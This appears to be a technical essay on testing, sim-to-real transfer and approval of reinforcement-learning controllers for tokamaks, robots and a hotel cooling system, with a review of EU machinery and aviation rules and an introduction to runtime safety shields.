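Testing can't reveal a failure in a state that nobody thought to include in the test space. If every test starts with a standing robot and nothing can lift it, a hanging robot will never appear, however long the search runs. Uesato and colleagues limited their search to the range of situations on which the policy had trained. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it estimates the failure rate only over the situations the tester has described. A proof over all states in a model likewise covers only the states the model includes.

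Adding a variable to the test space can bring in states that nobody had imagined. If testers let the height of the robot's feet above the floor vary, for example, the search can try cases where the robot is hanging. People who work with the machine are often best placed to suggest such variables, because they know what happens between official tests.

Tests in real surroundings can also reveal factors that nobody listed. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a search that uses a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator, to help choose tests for the target system. For a four-legged robot, the search started with 10 scenarios and chose 20 more. The failures occurred at high speeds, when the robot came close to boxes that were there only to mark the edge of the test area, and its obstacle avoidance stopped it.

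In the same way, Luo and colleagues discovered frozen sensors and conflicting constraints by running their controller in real buildings. But real operation reveals such problems slowly. A 45-day trial has a 95% chance of including a condition that arises at random once every 15 days on average. For a condition that arises once in five years, the chance is about 2%. A simulator will include such a condition only if somebody has thought of it.

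## What changes when a policy moves from the simulator to the machine?

A simulator lets engineers test a policy on a simulated machine before running it on the real one. The policy usually learned in the simulator too, so good results there may depend on features that the real machine doesn't share. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real machine. Fusion experiments are a good place to measure it, because researchers have published the errors of the same policies in both settings.

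### Why plasma and robot policies learn in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a hot, current-carrying plasma away from the walls. Plasmas that are taller than they are wide keep their heat better, but a small drift up or down grows exponentially unless the coils correct it within milliseconds. If control fails, the plasma can collapse in a disruption, which may put severe loads on the machine. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 discharges on this Chinese device ended in disruptions under conventional control, and that vertical drift accounted for 77% of those disruptions.

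A policy that starts with random actions would lose the plasma over and over, so nobody wants it to learn on the device. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, considered learning from records of past experiments instead, but doubted that the records were varied enough, particularly for plasma shapes that nobody had tried. Learning on the hardware is also a problem for walking robots, which may break from falls before they learn to walk.

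Simulation is safe but can be slow. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) needed about five hours of computing to simulate one second of plasma during training, so they ran 1,000 copies of the simulator at once.

### How a policy comes to depend on the simulator's errors

In the plant described earlier, each unit of push moves the system by *g* units. If the simulator has *g* = 1, an optimiser will select the rule that pushes back with the full error, because this removes the error in one step. Pushing back with 0.8 times the error scores lower because it leaves a fifth of the error.

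The ranking of the two rules can reverse on the real plant. If *g* is really 2.2, the full-error rule turns an error of 1 into −1.2 and then 1.44, and the error keeps growing. The 0.8 rule turns it into −0.76 and then 0.58, and the error eventually settles. The optimiser did not keep the 0.8 rule's safety margin because the margin did not improve the score in the simulator.

Searching through many policies widens the gap between simulator and machine scores, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose every candidate would score 70 on the machine, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest simulator score will be about 78 among ten candidates and about 86 among a thousand.

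A policy can also learn to exploit features of the simulator that the real machine lacks. To speed up training, Tracey and colleagues cut a long experiment into pieces and trained the policy on each piece separately. The coil currents reset at the start of each piece, so a policy could in principle learn to drive the coils hard just before a reset that doesn't happen on the real device. The researchers foresaw this and also trained the policy on the full sequence. They saw no sign of the problem in simulation or in a test on the tokamak. The training time for one task fell from about 40 hours to about 10.

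### One network for 19 coils

Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, ran their policies on the centre's tokamak, TCV, whose vessel is 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. In conventional tokamak control, engineers compute the initial coil currents beforehand. Separate PID loops then correct the plasma's position and current, and an outer loop corrects its shape, using a real-time estimate of the plasma's outline. A single neural network replaced all of this for part of each experiment.

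The simulator treats the coils and the vessel as coupled electrical circuits. It assumes that the plasma is the same all the way round the ring and that the forces on it balance at every moment:

J × B = ∇p

where J is the current density in the plasma, B is the magnetic field and ∇p is the pressure gradient. Another circuit equation gives the total plasma current. The model leaves out how heat and current spread through the plasma. It describes the pressure and current profiles with polynomials instead, and the team could vary their free parameters.

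The network acted 10,000 times a second. Each time, it received the targets for that moment and 92 readings: 34 from wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 from magnetic field probes, 19 coil currents, and the difference between the currents in two of the coils. It returned a voltage for each of the 19 coils. Other tasks took half of each cycle, which left 50 microseconds for the calculation. A larger network with a memory of past readings estimated returns during training, but only the smaller one ran on the tokamak. Training generally took one to three days with 5,000 simulators in parallel.

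Each component of the reward compared one quantity with its target and converted the error into a score between 0 and 1. The quantities included the plasma's current, its position, 32 points on its outline, and the location of any X-point, where the magnetic field in the vessel's cross-section is zero. The software then combined the scores in a way that gave most weight to the worst. Tracey and colleagues later used this formula, shown here with equal weights:

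R = Σ xᵢ e^(αxᵢ) / Σ e^(αxᵢ)

With α at −5, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.33, although their average is 0.6. Raising the 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the combined score to 0.44. A policy therefore can't make up for a poor shape by holding the current perfectly. Raising the 0.9 to 1.0 slightly lowers the combined score, to 0.32, which an inspector might question.

### Keeping the policy out of badly modelled regions

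A simulated run ended early, with a large negative reward, if the plasma met any of several termination conditions. Some enforced operating limits, such as those on the coil currents and on the edge safety factor, which measures how tightly the magnetic field lines wind around the plasma. Others covered regions where the team knew the simulator was inaccurate. Degrave and colleagues call this learned-region avoidance. The penalty trains the policy to avoid these regions, so it can't gain reward from the simulator's errors there.

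They used the same idea to handle a fault in the power supplies. When a coil's current changed direction and the requested voltage was too low, the supply could get stuck at zero current for an extended period. A reward component penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when the current had to cross zero.

The team also added noise and delay to the simulated sensors, and a delay and an offset to the simulated power supplies, all based on measurements. At the start of each run, the software drew new values for the plasma's resistivity and for the parameters that set its pressure and current profiles, within ranges taken from past experiments. The policy did not receive these values, so it had to find actions that worked across all of them. This method is called domain randomisation.

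### What the policies did on TCV

The first experiment took a plasma through the main phases of a discharge. The policy raised the current to 150 kA, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm, formed an X-point, and then returned the plasma to its starting condition and reduced the current for a safe shutdown. The researchers considered errors of up to 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable. In later experiments they tried more difficult shapes:

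| Experiment | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Main phases of a discharge | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Very tall plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for the international ITER experiment, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D shape) | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake" with two X-points moving together | 0.50 | 0.65 |

These are root-mean-square errors, and all are within the limits set for the first experiment. The tall plasma's instability had a growth rate of 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected drift would have nearly tripled in about seven control cycles. In another experiment, a policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the whole 200-millisecond test, and nobody adjusted any of the networks after training.

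The results are strong evidence that a policy trained in this simulator can work on this machine. They are less precise than they appear in the table, because no sensor measures the plasma's outline directly. The researchers reconstructed it afterwards from magnetic measurements, with a typical accuracy of 1 cm. They also report only one repeat of a test with the same controller, which performed similarly both times.

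One policy was rewarded only for holding the plasma's position and current. It made the plasma rounder, which made the task easier by removing the vertical instability. That was harmless here, but an operator who wanted a tall plasma would have needed to include its height in the reward.

### What protected the tokamak from the policy

The reward penalties and the conditions that ended a simulation early applied only during training. On the tokamak, they could affect a discharge only through the behavior the policy had learned from them.

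A conventional controller formed each plasma and held it until a preset handover time, so the policy never had to manage the start. Before deployment, the team ran an automated benchmark to confirm that the compiled network always finished its calculation in time. This was an inspection before use, but it tested the network's speed, not its behaviour.

Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For other tokamaks that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a separate layer of protection, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock (a mechanism that intervenes automatically when a limit is crossed).

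### Simulated gains and hardware gains

Tracey and colleagues tried to make the policies more accurate. The 2022 reward gave full marks for any shape error below 0.5 cm, so a policy gained nothing by improving further. They replaced it with a stricter reward that gave full marks only at zero, and tested the resulting policy on a simple task in which it had to hold a plasma steady for one second:

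| Policy | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| New training software, old reward | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| New training software, stricter reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The new software roughly halved the simulated error, and the error on the tokamak fell by a similar proportion. The stricter reward halved the simulated error again, but the error on the tokamak rose by almost a quarter. An engineer who chose between the last two policies in simulation would have picked the one that did worse on the tokamak. Each tokamak figure comes from one discharge, so the difference could be partly chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the range used in training and that the more finely tuned policy was more sensitive to this. The error was small at first and grew during the discharge, which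 fits that explanation.

The stricter reward worked better for the snowflake, at least until the plasma disrupted. The X-point error fell from 3.46 to 0.27 cm in simulation, or 92%, and from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on TCV, or 52% (Tracey and colleagues report 59.7% in the text, which doesn't match their error values). But on TCV the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. The 1.74 cm is an average over only the period before the policy lost control, so it makes the experiment look much better than it was.

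The 2022 policies also tended to settle slightly away from the target current. Unlike a PID loop, these networks had no record of past errors with which to correct the offset. Tracey and colleagues calculated the average error since the start of the run,

ēₜ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ) / t

and gave it to the network as an extra input. In simulation, this greatly reduced the offset in the plasma current and made the shape slightly less accurate. They did not report a hardware test of this change. A network with its own memory could learn to keep such a record, but they expected it to carry a greater risk of overfitting to the simulator.

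### DIII-D without a reconstructed plasma

At DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, the standard control system reconstructs the plasma's outline in real time and then corrects its shape. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained a network that skips the reconstruction and converts magnetic readings directly into commands for 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. Their experiments show how training conditions affect what a policy can tolerate.

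For the first controllers, the team started each simulated run with a random temperature but did not simulate the beams that heat the real plasma. The simulated plasma therefore cooled during every run, while continuous heating on the device kept the pressure up. One of these controllers held the plasma's centre in place but commanded about 15% less total coil current than in the reference case, and the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The first controllers' errors grew as the pressure rose.

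For the second group, the team kept the temperature and density profiles fixed during each run and multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4. These controllers held the outline within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm, and the centre did not visibly shift when the heating changed. The team had therefore reduced an error on the hardware by correcting the training conditions.

The X-point's position depends heavily on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, and this distribution was not randomised. The X-point error was typically about 4 cm vertically and 0.4 cm horizontally. The detailed error statistics cover the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 discharges with the same target, so they are weak evidence about other shapes.

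The standard system started each discharge, and the learned controller took over partway through. A separate loop that corrects vertical drift 20,000 times a second could stay on after that. When the researchers switched it off partway through one test, control did not get worse. Each controller was specific to one arrangement of the panel that connects the coils to their power supplies. If technicians rewired the panel, as they usually do for a new plasma shape, the earlier approval would no longer cover the system in use.

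### Fusion results from 2026

Xing and colleagues tested a frozen policy for controlling vertical position on EXL-50U in more than ten discharges. The policy took over from the usual PID controller during a preset time window and kept the plasma stable throughout it each time. In seven discharges, they compared the last 100 milliseconds of PID control with the first 100 of the policy. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the policy used less voltage every time. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect because the policy always ran after the PID controller.

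In one discharge, the policy kept controlling the plasma while the plasma current was being reduced. The plasma drifted from its target and the oscillations grew, although the same network had worked well moments earlier. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model, and expect better performance to require more robust designs or adjustment to fresh measurements.

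The record is also short. Even if ten discharges were independent and none failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence.

Sorokin, Stokolesov and Granovskiy (2026, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*) trained a policy for the DIII-D tokamak to follow plasma shape targets that changed every quarter of a second. They hid a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each training run so that the policy would tolerate sensor failures. In simulation, its average shape error was 2.01 cm on a fixed shape it had not trained on. On the tokamak, it carried out two manoeuvres, but the evidence that it followed the targets is qualitative.

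They also ran the policy in a second, independent simulator. This is a useful inspection before use, because a policy that relies on a quirk of its training simulator will probably do worse in another one. The test can't reveal errors that both simulators share.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux scheme on superconductor tokamak* reports more accurate shape tracking than PID on the Chinese tokamak EAST, in both simulation and experiment. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a neural-network alternative to deep reinforcement learning that achieved precise shaping on TCV.

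### Transfer methods for robots and buildings

A robot simulator needs values for the mass of each limb, the friction at each joint and under the feet, the strength of the motors, and the delay between a command and a movement. All of these values will be slightly wrong. Engineers can train the policy to tolerate the errors, measure the robot to reduce them, or train the simulator to correct its predictions.

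Domain randomisation trains for tolerance. If ξ stands for one set of simulator settings and G(π, ξ) for the return of policy π under those settings, training looks for the policy with the highest

J(π) = average of G(π, ξ) over the chosen range of ξ

Suppose *g* in the simple plant is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, and we want to minimize the average squared error after one step. The best multiplier for the push is then the average of *g* divided by the average of *g*², which is 1.167/1.75, or two-thirds.

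| Real value of *g* | Error left by the full-error rule | Error left by the two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| 3.5 | −2.50 | −1.33 |

The randomised rule does worse than the full-error rule at *g* = 0.5 and at *g* = 1, where the full-error rule is perfect. It does much better at *g* = 2, where the full-error rule makes the error swing between 1 and −1 forever. It also works beyond its training range, up to *g* = 3, but at *g* = 3.5 the error grows. Training on a wider range would make the rule more tolerant but also more cautious, so somebody has to decide which differences between the simulator and the machine are worth preparing for.

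In system identification, engineers reduce the uncertainty by sending known commands to the machine, recording its response, and adjusting the simulator until it responds the same way. In the simple plant, if a push of 1 moves the system by 1.4, the simulator's *g* should be 1.4. When Xing and colleagues ran the usual PID controller on a simulated version of one discharge, the plasma tended to escape, although the real plasma had stayed under control. They had to multiply the simulated position reading by 2.3 and add realistic noise before the simulation matched the real discharge. For another discharge the factor was 2.6, so a correction measured on one day may not fit another.

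A learned correction goes further than adjusting known parameters. The software compares the simulator's predictions with recordings from the machine and trains a network to predict the difference:

next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction

A network that learns to correct the simulator can capture effects that nobody has an equation for, such as play in a worn gearbox. But the network has learned only from states that the machine visited, and a policy trained on the corrected simulator may move into states where the correction is a guess. The early networks in Luo and colleagues' chiller trial are a warning, since they fitted the records well but did not account for the controller's own actions.

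In a building, the uncertain quantities include insulation, the heat stored in walls and furniture, the number of people inside, and the capacity of the equipment. Randomising them in the simulator would let one policy train for many buildings, or for one building whose details nobody has measured. For example, a policy might train on simulated houses that lose between 0.5 and 2 °C an hour with the heating off. It would be prepared for a draughty house, but not for one that loses 4 °C an hour because a window is open.

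### How far a successful transfer reaches

A policy that works in a test on the machine tolerates the differences between the simulator and the machine that were present during the test. No simulation can show this much, because the test includes differences that nobody knew about. The test does not show that the policy would tolerate larger differences or different ones.

A policy's performance can drop quickly outside its training conditions. Tracey and colleagues moved the target position of the plasma without retraining the policy. In simulation, the policy's reward, out of a possible 100, was 98.5 on the original target, 97.3 when the target moved by 2 cm, 84.7 at 10 cm and 33.5 at 20 cm, so a test at 2 cm would have given little indication of the result at 20 cm.

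A policy doesn't always fail outside the range it was trained on. One of the first DIII-D controllers was trained on a plasma with only short bursts of heating at 2 megawatts. It kept control under continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts, though with larger errors that disappeared when the heating stopped.

A policy can also fail within the range it was trained on. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained one policy to bring simulated EAST plasmas from a small initial state to many different final shapes and currents. They then tested it on 1,024 evenly spread combinations of targets from the training range. It formed the required type of plasma in 86% of cases and held it to the end of the run in 58%. For the highest third of plasma currents, it held the plasma to the end in only 28% of cases. Some of those targets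 may be physically impossible, and the researchers intend the policy for planning experiments, not for running them. The test is still a good model for inspection because it maps where in the training range the policy works.

In *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues propose using the training range as an operating limit. Engineers would expect known performance within it, and the machine's protection system would treat anything outside it as a failure. The protection system must therefore detect when the plasma leaves the range, but some of the relevant quantities are hard to observe. For example, Degrave and colleagues hid the randomised plasma parameters from their policy because no sensor on TCV measures them directly.

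## What does approval cover when a controller keeps learning?

A frozen policy that has passed every check can still become unsuitable as its machines age or the building changes use. Suppose one unit of push moves the system by one unit, and an engineer approves the rule that pushes back with 0.8 times the error. If a larger pump later makes one unit of push move the system by 2.6 units, each error will be 8% larger than the one before, even though the controller hasn't changed.

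Ali and colleagues, whose hotel controller has the valve reward discussed earlier, measured such a change. In December 2025, one of their two hotels used 26% more energy than it had a year earlier at the same peak enthalpy (a measure of the heat and moisture in the air). A statistical model of the hotel's energy use, fitted to older records, was then off by almost 8% on average.

Operators retrain to keep up with such changes, and Luo and colleagues did so every day. But each update changes the weights, the input-output function and the closed loop, while the test results are from the previous version. The operator must either keep using the approved controller as it gradually goes out of date or switch to an updated one that nobody has approved.

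### The building model that confused cause and effect

Ali and colleagues put one small computer in each hotel. It runs a forecasting network, a policy that chooses valve positions, and a separate baseline model that estimates how much energy the hotel would have used under its old controls. They had no physics simulator and no permission to experiment on the rooms, so they trained the first version of the policy in a model built from the hotel's records. To predict the effect of an action, this model found the seven most similar moments in those records and used the changes that followed them.

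The log was misleading because the existing controller opens the valves when rooms are hot, so hot rooms and open valves appear together. For some units, the model treated this correlation as the effect of opening the valve. For most of the others, moving the valve in the model had no effect. The model also wrongly predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened on 26 of 45 units, whereas the two rose together in the raw data. One policy trained for 600,000 steps without improving because the model did not respond to its actions.

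The engineers added corrections that forced energy and valve position to move in the same direction, which cut the error over six hours to about a sixth. They still abandoned the model. It captured cause and effect better for some units than for others, and policies trained from scratch led to situations that the log didn't contain. Every remedy that worked kept the policy closer to the recorded data, where a simulator was unnecessary. Each site also needed its own training on a more powerful computer, and the resulting frozen policy could not adapt.

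In the model, the policy had cut comfort violations on one unit from 57.4% to 42.3% and used 90.2% as much energy as the simulated version of the old control. Given the model's faults, Ali and colleagues are right to treat these numbers only as facts about the model.

### Learning at night from recorded data

The second version learns directly from the log. Each record contains a state, the command the valve carried out, the reward and the next state. At two in the morning, the software updates a copy of the policy up to 10,000 times, which takes about 45 minutes.

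Unrestricted learning from a log is risky, since the learner can come to overvalue actions that nobody has tried. In a replay of 60 days of records, the learner as first specified produced a policy whose valve positions were 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's. The corrected learner therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, called the anchor:

penalty = β × ((candidate's action − anchor's action) / 0.10)²

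Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and actions range from 0 to 1. The penalty for a difference of 20 percentage points is four times the penalty for a difference of 10.

If each newly installed policy became the next night's anchor, a shift of one point a night could add up to 30 points in a month without any single update looking large. Ali and colleagues instead anchor the live version to the first-generation policy. After four weeks, they want the median distance from that policy to be at most 5 points, though up to half the decisions could still differ by more.

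Before a candidate can replace the current policy, the software scores it on Sundays that it kept out of the training data. There are four measures, none of which needs a model of the building:

- how far the candidate's valve positions are from the recorded ones, and how often they sit at an extreme
- how closely its predicted returns match the returns in the records (an average error above 5 voids the scores that depend on those predictions)
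- an estimate of its return from recorded data, which Ali and colleagues trust only for its direction
- how often it departs from the existing controller in the physically sensible direction, counting only departures of at least 5 points

A policy that copied the old controller exactly would score very well on the first measure but save no energy. New test days are also added only once a week, so a sensor that fails on a Monday can affect several nights of training before any test day includes the fault.

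If a candidate is promoted, the software swaps the policy file in a single step between two decisions, so no decision can use a half-written network. It also reports which version is running. The software rolls back by copying the old file into place. This restores the old policy immediately, but rooms that have overheated stay hot until the old policy cools them.

Learning does not change the safety limits. A valve may move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. Other fixed rules make it hold a position for three cycles and ignore changes smaller than 2 points. An operator may switch a unit from shadow mode to active control, or the software may do so after at least five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%. The software switches the unit back automatically when the measured rate reaches 60%.

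No update can weaken these limits, but they are loose. Under the movement limit, a fully open valve takes at least 50 minutes to close, but it can then stay closed. Guests in that room would depend on the rule that returns the unit to shadow mode, and that rule takes effect only after a lot of discomfort.

### What 104 units in shadow mode have shown

Since 19 September 2026, the first-generation policy has run frozen in shadow mode, with no control over the valves, on 104 units in one of the hotels. It generally outputs a wider valve opening when a room is warmer, as it should. But its output jumps between extremes on the fan-coil units in individual rooms, a type it had never trained on. The fans in those units were also off in 23% of cycles, whereas the training records showed them always on.

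Shadow mode exposed two mismatches before the policy moved any valves. As Ali and colleagues state, it has not established any benefit to comfort or energy use, because the old controls produced every temperature in the log and the energy meter was awaiting repair. The evidence for the nightly learner is even weaker. Ali and colleagues say that the 60-day replay establishes its fitness to take control, but their results mostly describe how the uncorrected learner failed, and they do not yet report scores for the corrected one.

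Some faults cannot appear in shadow mode, however long it lasts, because the policy's outputs never affect the plant. Suppose one unit of push moves the plant by one unit, and the existing controller pushes back with 0.8 times the error, while a new policy would use 2.2 times. The existing controller shrinks each error to 0.2 times its size, but the new policy, once in control, would overshoot and make each error 1.2 times as large as the last.

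| Step | Error in shadow mode | Push the policy suggests | Error if the policy were in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.088 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.018 | −1.73 |

The policy's suggestions in the shadow log are always in the right direction, and they start large and then shrink. If the same policy were in control, it would make the error grow without limit. A reviewer could find this problem by calculating the next error from a plant model, but the log would not show it. The same limitation applies to the hotel policy, because one of its inputs is the valve position, which the old controller chose.

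Ali and colleagues rank the evidence for a controller in five levels:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison inside a building model | Which policy does better in the model | Whether the model is right |
| Scores on held-out records | How the policy relates to recorded behaviour | The effect of actions missing from the records |
| Shadow mode | What the policy advises on live data | The effect of following the advice |
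| Active pilot | Comfort and energy use under the policy | How much of the change is a real saving |
| Certified savings | Energy saved against an independent baseline, with a margin of error | Whether the saving lasts as the plant and policy change |

The hotel controller has reached the third. For the pilot, Ali and colleagues plan to alternate days between the old and new controls. They calculate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its value, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and that a 5% saving would take about four months. If the saving were 10%, the four-week result would be roughly 5% to 15%, with about a one in three chance that the true saving lay outside that range.

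The baseline is good enough for this only in some periods. It predicted total energy use to within 0.07% over 46 days that were not used to fit it, but it failed its bias test around the December change. A building that changes enough to need a new policy may also need a new baseline, in which case part of an apparent saving could come from the old baseline's error.

### Approving a version or approving a procedure

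A four-week pilot with nightly updates could involve 28 different policies. Its result would be evidence about the procedure that produced them, but would provide little information about the policy running on the last day. An operator can approve each version before it takes control, or approve the update procedure and let it install new versions within set limits.

If each version is approved separately, every test result refers to a single file. The workload depends on how often the policy changes. Nightly updates produce 365 versions a year, which would occupy more than three full-time reviewers at two working days per review. They also leave only a day to gather evidence on each version. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one day without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95% of days. A policy that changes every three months can run for about 90 days, and if all of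 them pass without a failure, the bound falls to about 3%.

In the second scheme, the inspector approves the update process: the sources of data, the size of change allowed, the tests a candidate must pass, the limits that no update can alter and the conditions for a rollback. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) describes software for this purpose. Each safety claim is a machine-readable record that holds the test result, the conditions under which it applies and a digital fingerprint of the model tested. An automated gate blocks any release that lacks the required claims. Zhao argues that a certification process lasting years cannot work for a system that changes weekly or daily. Zhao demonstrated the software on a text system that looks up documents, so the demonstration is not evidence that such a gate would catch a dangerous controller.

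How well the scheme works depends on the gate's error rate and how many candidates it screens. Suppose one candidate in 100 is harmful and the gate catches 95% of those. With nightly updates, there is a 17% chance that at least one harmful version gets through in a year. With weekly updates, the chance is under 3%. Frequent learning has to bring enough benefit to justify the added risk, and the fixed limits have to keep the harm tolerable when the gate fails.

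An inspector can test an update procedure by feeding it bad data. The hotel's forecasting network, for example, updates itself every five minutes. Its software rejects readings outside a plausible range and limits how much any weight can change in one cycle. The records contained three isolated temperature spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C, and after each one the forecasts settled within nine cycles, or 45 minutes. This is useful evidence about how the updates behave, whichever version is running, but it doesn't cover a slow fault. A thermometer that reads 1 °C too high for a week supplies 2,016 consecutive bad examples, all within the plausible range.

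Approval of a procedure also lapses when someone changes the procedure. The hotel's learner drifted by up to 90 points before the anchor was added, and the new version was designed to stay within 5. A reviewer who had approved the first specification would therefore have to start the review again.

These schemes suit different plants. In a hotel, a bad update means warm rooms and complaints, which a rollback can stop. On a tokamak, a bad update could cause a disruption within a fraction of a second, leaving no time for a rollback.

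### What European machinery law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that have such systems built in, if they perform a safety function. A safety function is a protective task whose failure could increase a risk, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near.

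The manufacturer can choose among three routes. In the first, the outside body examines a representative type, and the manufacturer then ensures that production matches it. In the second, the outside body assesses the manufacturer's full quality system. In the third, it verifies a single unit. Examining a type resembles approving a version, while assessing a quality system is closer to approving a procedure.

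The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen policies. Intertek (2025), a product-testing company, takes it to include any system trained by machine learning, even if the system stopped learning before deployment. On that reading, freezing a policy would not exempt it from the outside assessment. Intertek's view isn't binding, and the term could also cover only systems that keep changing, which fits its ordinary meaning at least as well. The regulation has no separate category for reinforcement learning.

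Other requirements apply to control systems more widely and restrict learning without banning it. The machine may not change its own settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A self-evolving control system that operates with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the foreseeable ways in which the system's behaviour is intended to evolve. The system must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and data on safety-related decisions for one year.

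The rules on later changes also leave room for planned updates. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities and must complete a new assessment. But the term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require further protective measures. A manufacturer who describes the nightly updates and their limits in advance therefore has a good argument that an ordinary update is not a substantial modification. The manufacturer would still have to show that no permitted update could create a hazard, which is much easier if fixed limits outside the network prevent it.

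*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission publishes them, manufacturers cannot know exactly what requirements a learning controller will have to meet.

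The Omnibus also narrowed what the AI Act counts as a safety component. It excludes systems intended solely to optimise performance, automate tasks or provide convenience, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A hotel controller that only balances comfort against energy use would probably fall outside the high-risk category. A system intended to stop equipment from overheating dangerously might fall inside it, even if the two controllers had learned very similar policies.

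### What aviation guidance leaves out

Aviation bodies set firmer limits. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a presentation by the committee writing the industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. It describes the standard's seventh draft. The first issue of the standard would cover only models that learned offline from labelled examples and do not adapt in service. Developers could use it only for functions up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of severity. The committee holds that a deployed model is ordinary software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

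This scope excludes both adaptive systems and reinforcement learning, so a policy trained by trial and error would fall outside the standard even if it were frozen. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. The ACAS Xu networks, which learned offline to reproduce a table, would meet the condition on training method, regardless of the severity level of their function.

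The schedule has slipped as well. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. It also lists a separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, due on 30 June 2027.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is also writing its AI rules in stages, with reinforcement learning left for later. It published its first proposed rules in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace, a drone-industry news site, reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

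In June 2026, EASA released a new draft of its concept paper, which is technical guidance and not yet law. The draft adds reinforcement learning and a third level of AI, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA thus sorts systems by how they learned and how independently they operate, but these categories don't determine whether a controller may keep learning in service. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can be frozen or keep learning at any level of automation.

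## What does a runtime shield guarantee?

A runtime shield is software that checks each action a policy proposes during operation, and blocks, alters or replaces unsafe ones before they reach the plant. Google's eight mechanisms for its cooling plants included simple checks of this sort. Because the shield is separate from the policy, retraining the policy does not change the limits the shield enforces. If a shield worked whatever the policy proposed, engineers could inspect the shield once and let the policy change freely.

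A shield can't just compare the next state with the written limits, because an action may break no limit and still make a later breach unavoidable. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can't stop it in time. The shield therefore has to keep the plant inside a smaller safety envelope, made up of states from which some available action always keeps it there. Control engineers call such a set control invariant. The four main designs find and enforce it in different ways:

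| Design | What it must know | When it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A backup controller, and the states from which it keeps the plant safe | When the proposed action would leave those states |
| Shield built from logical rules | The rules, and a model of the plant with a finite number of states | When the action could lead to a breach that no later action could prevent |
| Control barrier function | A formula for the safety margin, and the plant's equations | When the margin would shrink too fast |
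| Predictive safety filter | A plant model for planning ahead, and a safe state in which to end the plan | When no safe plan begins with the proposed action |

One simple room can illustrate all four. Its temperature T must not exceed 27 °C, and the cooling effort *u* can be anything from 0 to 1. One step later the temperature is

T_next = T + 1 − 1.5u

The room warms by 1 °C per step with no cooling and cools by 0.5 °C per step with full cooling. Suppose the room is at 26 °C and a policy trained to save energy keeps proposing *u* = 0.1.

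### Switching to a backup controller

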